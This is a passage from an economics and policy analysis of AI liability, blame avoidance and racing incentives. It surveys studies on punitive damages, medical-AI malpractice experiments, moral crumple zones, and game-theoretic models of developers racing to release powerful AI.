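In the worked example, which developer expects to pay more depends on how often punitive damages are awarded. In the experiment, the median punitive award was 1.25 times the compensation when the company did no analysis and 12.5 times when it followed the government's method. Suppose those ratios carried over to AI and courts held both developers liable for every accident. Suppose also that the higher ratio applied to the careful developer because it had written down why it accepted the remaining 0.5% risk. If punitive damages were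 awarded after every accident, the careful developer would expect to pay $77.5 million, including the cost of its precaution, and a solvent reckless one $45 million. If they were awarded after 8.6% of accidents, the careful developer would expect to pay $20.4 million and the reckless one $22.2 million. The careful developer would expect to pay more only if punitive damages were awarded after more than about 13% of accidents.

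That is close enough to worry a careful company's lawyers, though the calculation probably overstates the danger. Courts would clear the careful developer in at least some cases. The US Supreme Court has also suggested keeping punitive damages below ten times compensation, as Viscusi (2012) notes in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*

### Keeping findings off paper

Fear of a jury can change what companies do even if the fear is exaggerated. In 2014 GM recalled millions of cars with faulty ignition switches, which had by then caused 13 documented deaths. An investigation that GM commissioned found that people there avoided frank talk about safety. GM told staff not to use the word "defect", and managers would nod in agreement to fixes that none of them meant to carry out. Viscusi argues that this culture was probably a response to earlier verdicts over risk analyses. He points out that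 carmakers used to write such analyses and juries punished them, and he found no recent ones at GM. This evidence is circumstantial, and managers who wanted to avoid responsibility inside the company might have behaved the same way. Despite their silence, GM still paid a $35 million fine for failing to report the defect and later $900 million to settle a federal criminal case.

Cybersecurity provides more direct evidence. After a suspected break-in, companies increasingly call a lawyer first, and the lawyer then coordinates the technical investigation. One reason is legal privilege, which can protect work done for a lawyer from disclosure to the other side in a lawsuit. In *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response* (2022), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods were still unsure how far concern about privilege altered investigations. They then interviewed security staff,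 lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and brokers.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) concludes that lawyers' efforts to keep findings confidential often weaken the security of their clients and of society. According to the FAIR Institute's summary of the study, lawyers influence both routine risk assessments and post-incident reports to avoid leaving a paper trail that a court could obtain.

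Lawyers' published advice fits this account. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) recommends leaving repairs out of the investigators' brief, because courts are more willing to protect work that serves a legal purpose. According to guidance on the legal site JD Supra, technical findings, recommended repairs and wide circulation inside the company all weaken the claim to confidentiality. These also make a report useful to the engineers who have to prevent the next break-in. Companies often lose the argument over confidentiality anyway, according to an interview with Wolff and Schwarcz on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, so some end up with a report that is neither useful nor confidential.

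The interviews describe companies recording less because they expect lawsuits, which is good evidence for part of the deployment claim. They don't measure how many break-ins result from this. They also don't show that careful companies suffer most, though a company that wants to learn from an incident loses more by not writing about it than one that wouldn't have investigated anyway.

### Whether documentation lowers exposure

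Kierans and colleagues give AI companies the opposite advice, arguing that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's liability because it demonstrates care. They support this with case studies of nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity. The argument makes sense for negligence, because a developer that took care may still have to convince a court that it did, and dated test results are more convincing than an engineer's memory several years later.

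The case studies support this claim only weakly, however. In nuclear power, the claim rests on research with judges, attorneys and insurers, who thought that good governance records could reduce liability. American nuclear operators also benefit from a legal cap on what they must pay, however well they keep records. Aviation regulators demand documentation from every maker of flight software, so there are no makers without it to compare them with. In healthcare, courts struggle to tell a doctor's mistake from a software fault. Better records would help them find who was responsible, but that might be the developer. None of the four cases compares what two companies paid for the same harm when only one had kept records. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy may give some firms a short-term advantage.

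A careful developer's records can raise its liability by helping victims trace accidents to it, or lower it by helping to prove that it took care. Suppose that, without records, victims of the careful developer in the worked example could trace 30% of its accidents, and courts would wrongly find it negligent in 80% of those cases. It would then pay for 24% of its accidents. If its records let victims trace every accident, they would lower its liability only if they also cut the rate of wrongful findings from 80% to below 24%. Good records might well do that. Under strict liability, care is no defence, so records can reduce liability only by showing that something else caused the harm.

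### Reputation

A good reputation can also make a failure more expensive for a company. In *The Liability of Good Reputation* (2006), Mooweon Rhee and Pamela Haunschild studied recalls in the American car industry between 1975 and 1999 and found that carmakers with better reputations tended to suffer a larger market penalty after a recall. They argue that buyers expect more from these companies and so react more strongly to a defect.

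If AI customers behave like car buyers, a developer known for safety will lose more business over a given failure than one that people expected less of. But the study compares carmakers' reputations rather than their precautions, and a company can keep a good reputation for years after it stops deserving one. The study also measures the loss from each recall, so a careful carmaker could still lose less overall by having fewer recalls, and its reputation may have brought in extra sales between them.

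### When customers pay for safety

Customers can reward care before anything goes wrong. In Viscusi's account, a market of fully informed buyers would produce the right level of safety without any liability law. But buyers can't respond to a hidden risk, such as the benzene discovered in Perrier water in 1990, and they have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. A driver cares whether faulty brakes might injure a pedestrian, but has a financial reason to care only to the extent that the driver would have to pay for the injury.

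Businesses that build on an AI model can usually judge it better than most consumers can, and they lose money when its failures damage their reputation. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a single provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. One example is travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over the price of access. The firms add their own safety training and then compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money, through lost reputation or regulatory penalties, and more safety data makes accidents rarer.

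In this model, competition generally leads firms to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. Suppose two firms sell fairly similar products, and each has costs equal to 40% of the highest price anyone would pay. Under Tsoy's formula, with his measure of similarity set at one half, a firm that cuts its costs by a quarter through greater safety raises its profit by about 49%, before paying for the safety work, while its rival's profit falls by about 11%. The firm would spend up to 49% of its original profit on that work, although the two firms' combined gain is only 38% of one firm's original profit.

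A provider that sells to other businesses may spend too little on safety, because its work benefits every firm that uses the model but it recovers only part of that benefit through access fees. Tsoy has no data on actual spending, and his analysis covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks. The incentive to spend on safety also depends on firms losing something when accidents happen. A travel agency loses customers if its chatbot misleads them, but may lose nothing if the same model helps a criminal defraud someone else.

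The model also assumes that firms know how much safety they are getting. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect this to become less true. They argue that computing power keeps lowering the cost of having AI do a task, while the cost of checking the result depends on scarce human time. People could check the output of the first popular uses of AI, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, in seconds. As AI agents take on longer tasks, checking becomes too expensive, and it becomes profitable for each company to deploy them unchecked even though the risk falls partly on others. Catalini, Hui and Wu warn that reckless deployment could outcompete safe deployment unless liability makes companies bear that risk.

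In a standard economic account, good products lose out when buyers can't recognise them. Suppose buyers would pay $100 for a checked AI system and $60 for an unchecked one, and checking costs $25. If buyers can tell the two apart, checking earns a developer an extra $40, more than it costs. If they can't, and half the systems on sale have been checked, they will pay about $80 for any of them. A developer that stops checking saves $25 and still gets about $80. As more developers stop, the price falls towards $60 and the checked systems disappear.

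*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) simulates a market in which users choose between AI systems without knowing which are reliable. A simple label can steer them away from poor systems if it reliably flags low accuracy. But some poor systems do well in tests and badly in other situations, and users still can't tell these from good ones unless the label covers that weakness too.

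Catalini and colleagues may overestimate the cost of checking, because one independent tester can examine a model on behalf of thousands of buyers. Such testing would help most with risks to the buyers themselves. If a company learns that its preferred model is unusually good at helping hackers break into other people's networks, it has little financial reason to pay more for a safer one.

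## Why careful organisations hold back, and when that is a mistake

The calculations so far treat a company as one decision-maker adding up its own costs. In practice a manager decides, and managers have careers to protect. If a hospital's new AI system injures a patient, someone will want to know who approved it. If the hospital never buys the system and a patient dies whom the system would have saved, probably nobody will find out. A manager can therefore have good personal reasons to turn down a system that the hospital ought to buy.

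Managers can also be too cautious even when they aren't thinking about blame. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that people tend to treat each decision as unique, and so overlook how far risks even out across many decisions. If ten managers in one organisation were each offered a project with an even chance of gaining $3 million or losing $1 million, each might well refuse because of the 50% chance of a loss. But if all ten went ahead, the organisation would expect to gain $10 million and would lose money overall only about 5% of the time. The risk of an overall loss is this low only if the projects fail independently. Ten projects built on the same AI model might not, because one fault could affect them all.

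In government, the incentive to be cautious may be stronger. Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. The tactics he lists include keeping a subject off the agenda, passing the buck and jumping on the bandwagon. Jumping on the bandwagon can lead an official to adopt AI as well as to avoid it, because once most agencies use a system, an official who declines it has to explain why.

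Psychologists also describe an omission bias, in which people judge harm from an action more harshly than equal or greater harm from doing nothing. In a 1990 experiment, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron described to participants a vaccine that could kill a child, though less often than the disease it prevented, and many still refused it. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb later blamed flawed procedures for such results and found little sign of the bias in their own experiments. Even without this bias, someone injured by a product can try to sue, while someone who would have benefited from an unreleased product usually can't prove the loss.

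### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

Hospitals face this imbalance now. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, using medical AI is not yet customary and failing to use it is not yet negligent. A hospital that buys none therefore faces little legal risk for that decision, while one that buys it has a lot of compliance work to do. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* reports that Britain's National Health Service (NHS) lists 29 compliance steps for deploying AI, 20 of them required by law. The same article argues that a doctor could in principle be liable for not using a high-performing tool that would probably have prevented a misdiagnosis.

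Doctors who already have such a tool can get into trouble for following its bad advice or for rejecting its good advice. Several experiments with mock jurors have tested which is worse for the doctor.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) analysed answers from 1,356 American adults. Each read about a cancer patient whose doctor consulted an AI system about the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every case. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means less liability.

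Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American juries decide for themselves.

| AI advised | Doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
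|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose | Unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose | Standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose | Unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected advice to use the standard dose. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, refusing it didn't protect the doctor. The Americans in 2020 rated a doctor who refused somewhat lower than one who accepted, and the later groups showed no significant difference. Legal scholars had expected courts to punish doctors for following unorthodox advice from a computer, and these results suggest the scholars were too pessimistic. But neither experiment included a doctor without AI, so neither can show whether having the tool raises or lowers liability.

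Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues showed more than 1,300 people two malpractice cases, one of them about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found. Without AI, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did, and that fell to about a third when participants learned how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. When the AI had spotted the bleed and the radiologist had not, nearly 75% sided with the patient.

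So the tool lowered perceived liability when it made the same mistake as the radiologist and raised it when it was right and the radiologist was wrong. But the chance of harm matters too, as Tobia and colleagues point out, so a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool also needs to know how many mistakes it would prevent. Suppose 100 missed bleeds a year end in court. Without AI, radiologists would lose about 56 of the cases. With AI, the worst case for them is that it flagged every bleed they still missed, and they lose 75% of the remaining cases. They would still lose fewer cases in total if the tool prevented more than about a quarter of the misses. A hospital that turned the tool down because of the 75% figure would wrongly be judging it by the share of cases lost instead of the total number lost.

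How a hospital uses the tool also affects whether people blame the radiologist. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment with 282 mock jurors, in which the AI again spotted a bleed that the radiologist missed. Nearly 75% of participants faulted a radiologist who read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% for one who had also read it beforehand. The second reading takes time, but unlike avoiding AI, it could also catch errors.

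Grayson Baird, a co-author, thinks the consequences of disagreeing with AI and being wrong are now so serious that radiologists have reason to go along with it. Patients then face unnecessary scans and worry. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey, 21 of 65 radiologists were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the AI. This fear may fade with practice. Radiologists in an NHS trial of chest X-ray software named liability as their main ethical and legal worry beforehand, but soon became comfortable overruling the software, according to *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*.

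### When the nearest person takes the blame

A radiologist who overrules an AI system has at least made a decision, but other operators take the blame for failures they could hardly control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Here the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the machine's reputation.

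One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, and the reading the operators relied on instead misled them. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe whose repair set off the accident. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) predicts that if a medical chatbot recommends a harmful drug, the blame will similarly fall on the nurse whose job was to catch the error.

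Four experiments reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) offer some support. They involved about 1,800 people in all and mostly concerned harmful mistakes in bank lending. Participants assigned a human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the human's teammate was an AI than when it was another person, apparently because they thought the AI had less freedom to act. They did so even when they imagined themselves as the human. The researchers didn't preregister the experiments, and their scenarios left it unclear who had made the mistake, so clear evidence of who was at fault might change the result.

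Other people blame the machine, as some mock jurors did in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) worry that blaming AI lets institutions escape blame. They discuss a lawsuit alleging that the insurer UnitedHealth denied patients care using an algorithm it knew had a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made every coverage decision.

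The organisation that chose the system may get less than its share of the blame, whether people blame the operator or the machine. Its frontline staff then have reason to be too cautious, while the executives who bought the system have reason to be too bold. Requiring a person to approve each output without giving them time to check it doesn't help, and it lets others blame them when the system fails.

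### Why young companies make the opposite mistake

Kahneman and Lovallo also explain excessive boldness. People make overly optimistic forecasts because they rely on their own plans instead of on how similar projects turned out. Timid managers in a large organisation may cancel out some of that optimism, but a start-up whose founder makes the decisions has fewer people to say no. When Arnold Cooper and colleagues surveyed nearly 3,000 new business owners in the 1980s, a third put their own chance of success at 100%. That is optimism about business rather than safety, but Trout expects overconfidence to distort how AI companies handle catastrophic risks too, because the industry is young and full of venture-backed start-ups.

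Their investors can favour gambling without being overconfident. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of twenty start-ups. If every company plays safe, each will be worth $20 million. If every company gambles, each has a 10% chance of being worth $500 million and otherwise fails. Gambling earns the fund $1 billion on average instead of $400 million, though about eighteen companies will collapse. This is the same pooling of risk that the ten managers neglected, and it is sensible as far as the fund's own money goes. But the fund, like a judgment-proof company, has little financial reason to care how much harm a failing start-up does to strangers.

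Experience may not correct these attitudes. In the $1 billion example, 98 out of 100 developers that skip the testing never cause the accident. Their founders can truthfully say that they skipped it and nothing went wrong. These founders are also more likely than the other two to still be in business and able to advise new founders.

### Attackers and defenders in cyber security

The imbalance is clearest in cyber security. If a hospital's security team lets an automated tool repair its systems and the repair takes the patient records offline, the team has to answer for it. An attacker whose tool fails can move on to the next target. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, some of them in hospitals, and Delta Air Lines sued the company.

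Meanwhile, on 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). AI had made attackers faster and more persistent and had cut their costs, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new. The agency judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen (CyberScoop, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

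Doing nothing is therefore getting more dangerous. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, blamed the danger on vulnerabilities that organisations had "tolerated for far too long". Horne added that big technology providers now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. Each update could break something, and a manager who postpones it avoids that risk for now.

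The NCSC's findings also suggest that delaying ordinary security updates is a mistake, though a hospital may be wise to keep an AI agent from changing live systems without supervision. Organisations can also be blamed for inaction. The credit agency Equifax failed to fix a known flaw in 2017, lost the data of about 147 million people, and later agreed to pay at least $575 million.

### Telling useful caution from blame avoidance

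An organisation can check whether it is being too cautious by comparing the harm it should expect if it deploys a system with the harm it should expect if it doesn't. The second estimate has to include the harm to people the system would have helped.

Suppose a hospital is considering a diagnostic tool that will prevent 20 serious injuries a year if it works as well there as it did elsewhere, and cause 60 if it doesn't. The hospital thinks there is a 70% chance that it works. On average, deploying it now would cause 4 more injuries a year than it prevented, so the hospital is right to wait.

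Refusing for good would be wrong, though. Suppose a six-month trial would settle whether the tool works. Over five years, running the trial and deploying the tool only if it passed would prevent 63 injuries on average, while refusing would prevent none. But if the hospital were 99% sure that the tool works, deploying at once would prevent about 96 injuries, and holding the trial first only 89. The trial is worth the delay only if the hospital is less than about 97% sure. These figures assume that the trial harms nobody and that, without it, the hospital would never notice a bad tool. A hospital that monitored results closely could reasonably start sooner.

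Delay is useful when it could change the decision. A manager who can't name any result that would lead to approval is probably avoiding blame.

The comparison is harder for a developer about to release a powerful model to the public. A hospital can count missed diagnoses, but nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that a new model contributes to a disaster. A small change in the estimate of that chance can reverse the result of the comparison.

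## How a rival's conduct changes a careful developer's choice

A developer that delays a release for six months may lose customers to a rival that didn't wait, while a hospital usually keeps its patients if it puts off a new tool for that long. The lost sales can matter more to the developer than anything a court might do.

Suppose that care in the $1 billion example also costs the developer $50 million in sales, because a faster rival reaches the customers first. Without those lost sales, the developer's expected cost under strict liability was $15 million with care and $20 million without, assuming it could pay for the harm in full and victims always traced the harm to it. The lost sales raise the expected cost with care to $65 million, so the developer now skips the precaution.

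Under strict liability, damages would have to exceed four times the harm to make taking the precaution cheaper than skipping it. At exactly four times, the developer expects to lose $80 million either way. Under negligence, damages above three times the harm are enough, if courts clear a developer that took care. The $50 million in sales lost to the rival's head start is only an assumption. If damages equal the harm, skipping the precaution becomes cheaper once taking it would lose the developer more than $5 million in sales under strict liability, or $10 million under negligence.

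The developer is still reckless in the sense defined at the start, even though care would cost it $60 million and prevent only $15 million of harm. Most of the $50 million in lost sales isn't a cost to society, because the rival earns it instead. A court applying Learned Hand's formula would have to decide whether to count lost sales as part of the burden of the precaution. If it did, it would clear the developer, and developers could use competition as an excuse for skipping tests.

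Now suppose the rival is an identical company facing the same choice, and whichever releases first takes $50 million in sales from the other. The table gives one developer's expected cost in millions of dollars, with extra sales counted as a negative cost.

| | Rival takes the precaution | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes the precaution | 15 | 65 |
| Developer skips it | −30 | 20 |

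Whatever the rival does, skipping the precaution leaves the developer $45 million better off. Both companies therefore skip it and expect to pay $20 million each, rather than the $15 million each they would have paid if both had taken it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The two companies are equally rich, equally liable and equally cautious by temperament, and the court blames both correctly. A race can therefore produce unsafe deployment even where blame is shared fairly. Customers who pay more for tested systems would weaken the incentive to skip testing, and a rule requiring both companies to test would remove it.

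### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race, which does not include courts. Several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

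Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose a team lowers its safety level by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01/*μ*, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But with *n* teams it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster is now 0.01 more likely. The gain and the loss balance when

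*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety, if that comes to more than 1. So teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when they dislike each other more. They take more when *μ* is high, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', the weaker teams skip precautions to make up for their lower capability. If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and so runs a 70% risk of disaster. A leader that is at least 1 ahead takes every precaution.

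The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams and extra teams both make a disaster more likely, as expected. More information does too, which was a surprise. There are exceptions. For example, extra teams make a disaster less likely when skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to cut corners.

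Every team in this model has the same attitude to risk, and a disaster harms the winner as much as anyone else. A leader is more dangerous when a rival is close behind. A developer could therefore be careful one year and reckless the next because a rival has caught up, even if its management and liability haven't changed.

The assumptions are restrictive, though. There is a single prize, and the teams choose their safety level only once. All safety work slows a team down, though in practice some of it also improves the product. The teams also cannot make deals. In *AI races*, an unpublished paper, Ord argues that a race to very low safety is an unlikely equilibrium because every company has better options, such as drawing lots to decide who drops out or enforcing an agreement to publish safety research. Those options do look better for everyone, but each requires either trust between the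 companies or someone who can enforce the deal.

### One wrong judgement is enough

A single developer's mistake may be enough to cause a dangerous release, even without a race. Suppose five developers could each release the same dangerous system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 41%.

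*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) named this problem. Everyone in the paper's model wants what is best for the world, and they differ only in their estimates of what that is. The most optimistic of them acts, so the group acts too often. One of the paper's examples is the grazier Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but hadn't.

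The 41% figure is correct only if the five developers' judgements are independent. If all five rely on the same safety test, they are right or wrong together, and the chance of a release falls to 10%. If they rely on the same test half the time, the chance is about 25%.

The five developers could do better by pooling their judgements and releasing the system only when a majority thought it safe. A wrong release would then require three independent mistakes, and the chance would be below 1%. But a majority vote doesn't protect against a flaw in a test they all use, and in that case the chance stays at 10%. Shared testing tools therefore make it less likely that one developer alone will release a system by mistake, but they also make a second opinion less useful.

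Developers may also refuse to share what they know, or may disagree about the same evidence. For such cases, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each developer set a higher threshold for acting. A developer about to release a system should ask how likely it is to be right if all the others have looked at the same system and held back. In one of their calculations, an agent acting alone should go ahead whenever it estimates that the benefits exceed the harms. With four agents, each should go ahead only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above the break-even point. They also recommend deferring to institutions, such as laws, that take the decision away from any single agent.

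The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one person can block a decision. If five managers must all approve a useful medical tool, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the hospital turns it down 41% of the time. Deferring to the group isn't always wise either, since some people who acted without permission were right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects that those who proposed the principle of deferring concede that history doesn't clearly support it.

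Higher damages do little about mistakes of this kind. Suppose a developer thinks its system has a 0.1% chance of causing the $1 billion harm, when the true figure is 2%. It expects to pay $1 million in damages. Even if it believed the $10 million precaution would remove the whole risk, the precaution would seem worth buying only if damages exceeded ten times the harm, or sixty times if the developer also counted the $50 million in lost sales as a cost.

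### When a disaster would hit the rival too

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first posted in December 2025) models disasters that would hurt a company's rivals as much as the company itself. It concludes that the prospect of such a disaster, however bad, would not necessarily make all the companies slow down.

Suppose two players are racing to release a very powerful AI system. Releasing it costs $10 billion, and it has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is safe, it is worth $40 billion to whoever releases it first and nothing to the other. If it isn't, each player loses $200 billion. The first to release expects to gain $32 billion from the system, lose $40 billion from the possible disaster and pay the $10 billion, for an overall loss of $18 billion. A player therefore does better by waiting if its rival also waits. But if the rival releases the system,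 the player that waited expects to lose $40 billion, which is $22 billion worse than releasing first.

The expected $40 billion loss from disaster appears in both sums, so it cancels out. If the disaster were ten times as costly, going first would still be $22 billion better.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values in which players race despite an expected loss. In this example, going first beats coming second above $12.5 billion and is profitable on average above $62.5 billion, so the region lies between those two values. A worse disaster raises the upper limit but not the lower one, so the region grows.

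Liability breaks the symmetry if it falls only on the player that released the system. Tan calculates that a private liability of twice each player's loss, or $400 billion in this example, is enough. The loss is doubled because a release puts both players at risk. Neither player then releases the system unless it is worth at least $112.5 billion, the point at which the expected benefits cover both players' expected losses. A smaller liability would still raise the threshold from $12.5 billion, but by less.

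A player might be unable to pay after a disaster, so Tan proposes requiring each player to deposit the money in advance. A player would forfeit the deposit if it released a system without independent safety certification, whether or not anything went wrong. Tan admits that no company or country could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and that a player might willingly forfeit a very large sum to win a race for dominance. The proposal makes more sense for disasters that are serious but survivable.

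A player's belief that it is more careful than its rival can make things worse, because it gives the player another reason to go first. Suppose a player believes that its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Going first would reduce the chance of a $200 billion loss by ten percentage points, which is worth $20 billion. Tan calls this a "saviour premium". In this example it exceeds the whole cost of release, so the player would rather go first even if its system earned nothing. If the player is right about its rival, and the rival would have released, going first makes everyone safer. But each player may believe that it is the more careful one, and at most one of them can be right.

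The model depends on the assumption that a player who holds back simply gets beaten. Tan defends this assumption by arguing that the race has already started. If holding back might persuade the rival to hold back too, the size of the disaster would matter again. The size of the disaster also cancels out only when the rivals share the loss. In the $1 billion example, the victims are third parties and only the developer that injured them has to pay, so a larger harm still gives that developer more reason to take care.

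### When rivals can watch and respond

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop the assumption that a company must lose if it slows down. They wrote the paper in September 2026, the same month that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to slow the development of the most advanced AI.

Their model has two firms, each of which can choose any speed from a complete pause to full speed, and change it at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than the firms' full speed. As long as the leading firm's technology doesn't get ahead of safety research, there is no danger. Once it does, a disaster could happen at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's.

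Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with restraint. Under restraint, a leader that isn't too far ahead of safety research waits for both its rival and the research to catch up. Both firms then move at the pace of the research. The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is.

Suppose a firm's profits grow by 20% a year when it develops at full speed, and a rival doing the same cuts that growth by 10 percentage points. Suppose also that safety research moves at half of full speed, and that the risk of disaster is constant once the technology is ahead of the research.

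- If the risk is below about 5% a year, the firms race. Racing adds about 5 points a year to the growth of both firms' profits, which is more than the danger costs them.
- Between about 5% and 10%, they may race or hold back. Both would do better under restraint, but a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up about 10 points of growth a year, so racing is still the best reply to a racer.
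- Above about 10%, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader would gain by slowing down even if its rival didn't.

In the middle range, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so two industries with the same risks, laws and kinds of managers could end up behaving quite differently. Even under the strategy of restraint, a leader that is already far ahead of safety research keeps racing, because it would lose too much by waiting.

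These thresholds reflect only the danger to the firms, and the public may have much more to lose. With a 3% annual risk, both firms would race, however many other people the disaster would harm. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier if firms also considered losses to society. Liability could make them do so, unless the disaster left them unable to pay damages.

Greater danger never discourages racing in Tan's model, but eventually stops it in Fudenberg and Koh's. The results differ because Tan assumes that if a company slows down, its rival releases its system anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival also wants to avoid the disaster, can see that the leader has slowed, and may slow down too. Which model is more realistic probably depends on how well companies can observe each other and how quickly a lead becomes permanent.

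AI companies use models internally before anyone outside sees them. When Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model and deploying it, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm can speed up in secret and build a lead before its rival notices. They suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the companies could help. Armstrong and his co-authors found that information about capabilities made a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model act only once and can respond to what they learn only by cutting corners. Information is more useful to companies that can reward each other's restraint.

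### People playing the race for money

None of these models shows how people behave, but an earlier one provided a game that people could play. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates developers that either always take precautions or never do, and that tend to copy whoever is earning more. When skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast and a large prize is within reach, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. If a developer that never takes precautions has between a 33% and a 78% chance of disaster, unsafe development spreads even though the developers would do better if all of them were safe. The problem shrinks when a few developers have many more connections than the rest.

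The Anh Han, who worked on that model, later ran a similar race with real people (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*). Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. If both chose safe, each earned 1 unit of play money, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

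The winner could still lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of getting nothing from the race. Losers kept their small earnings from each round.

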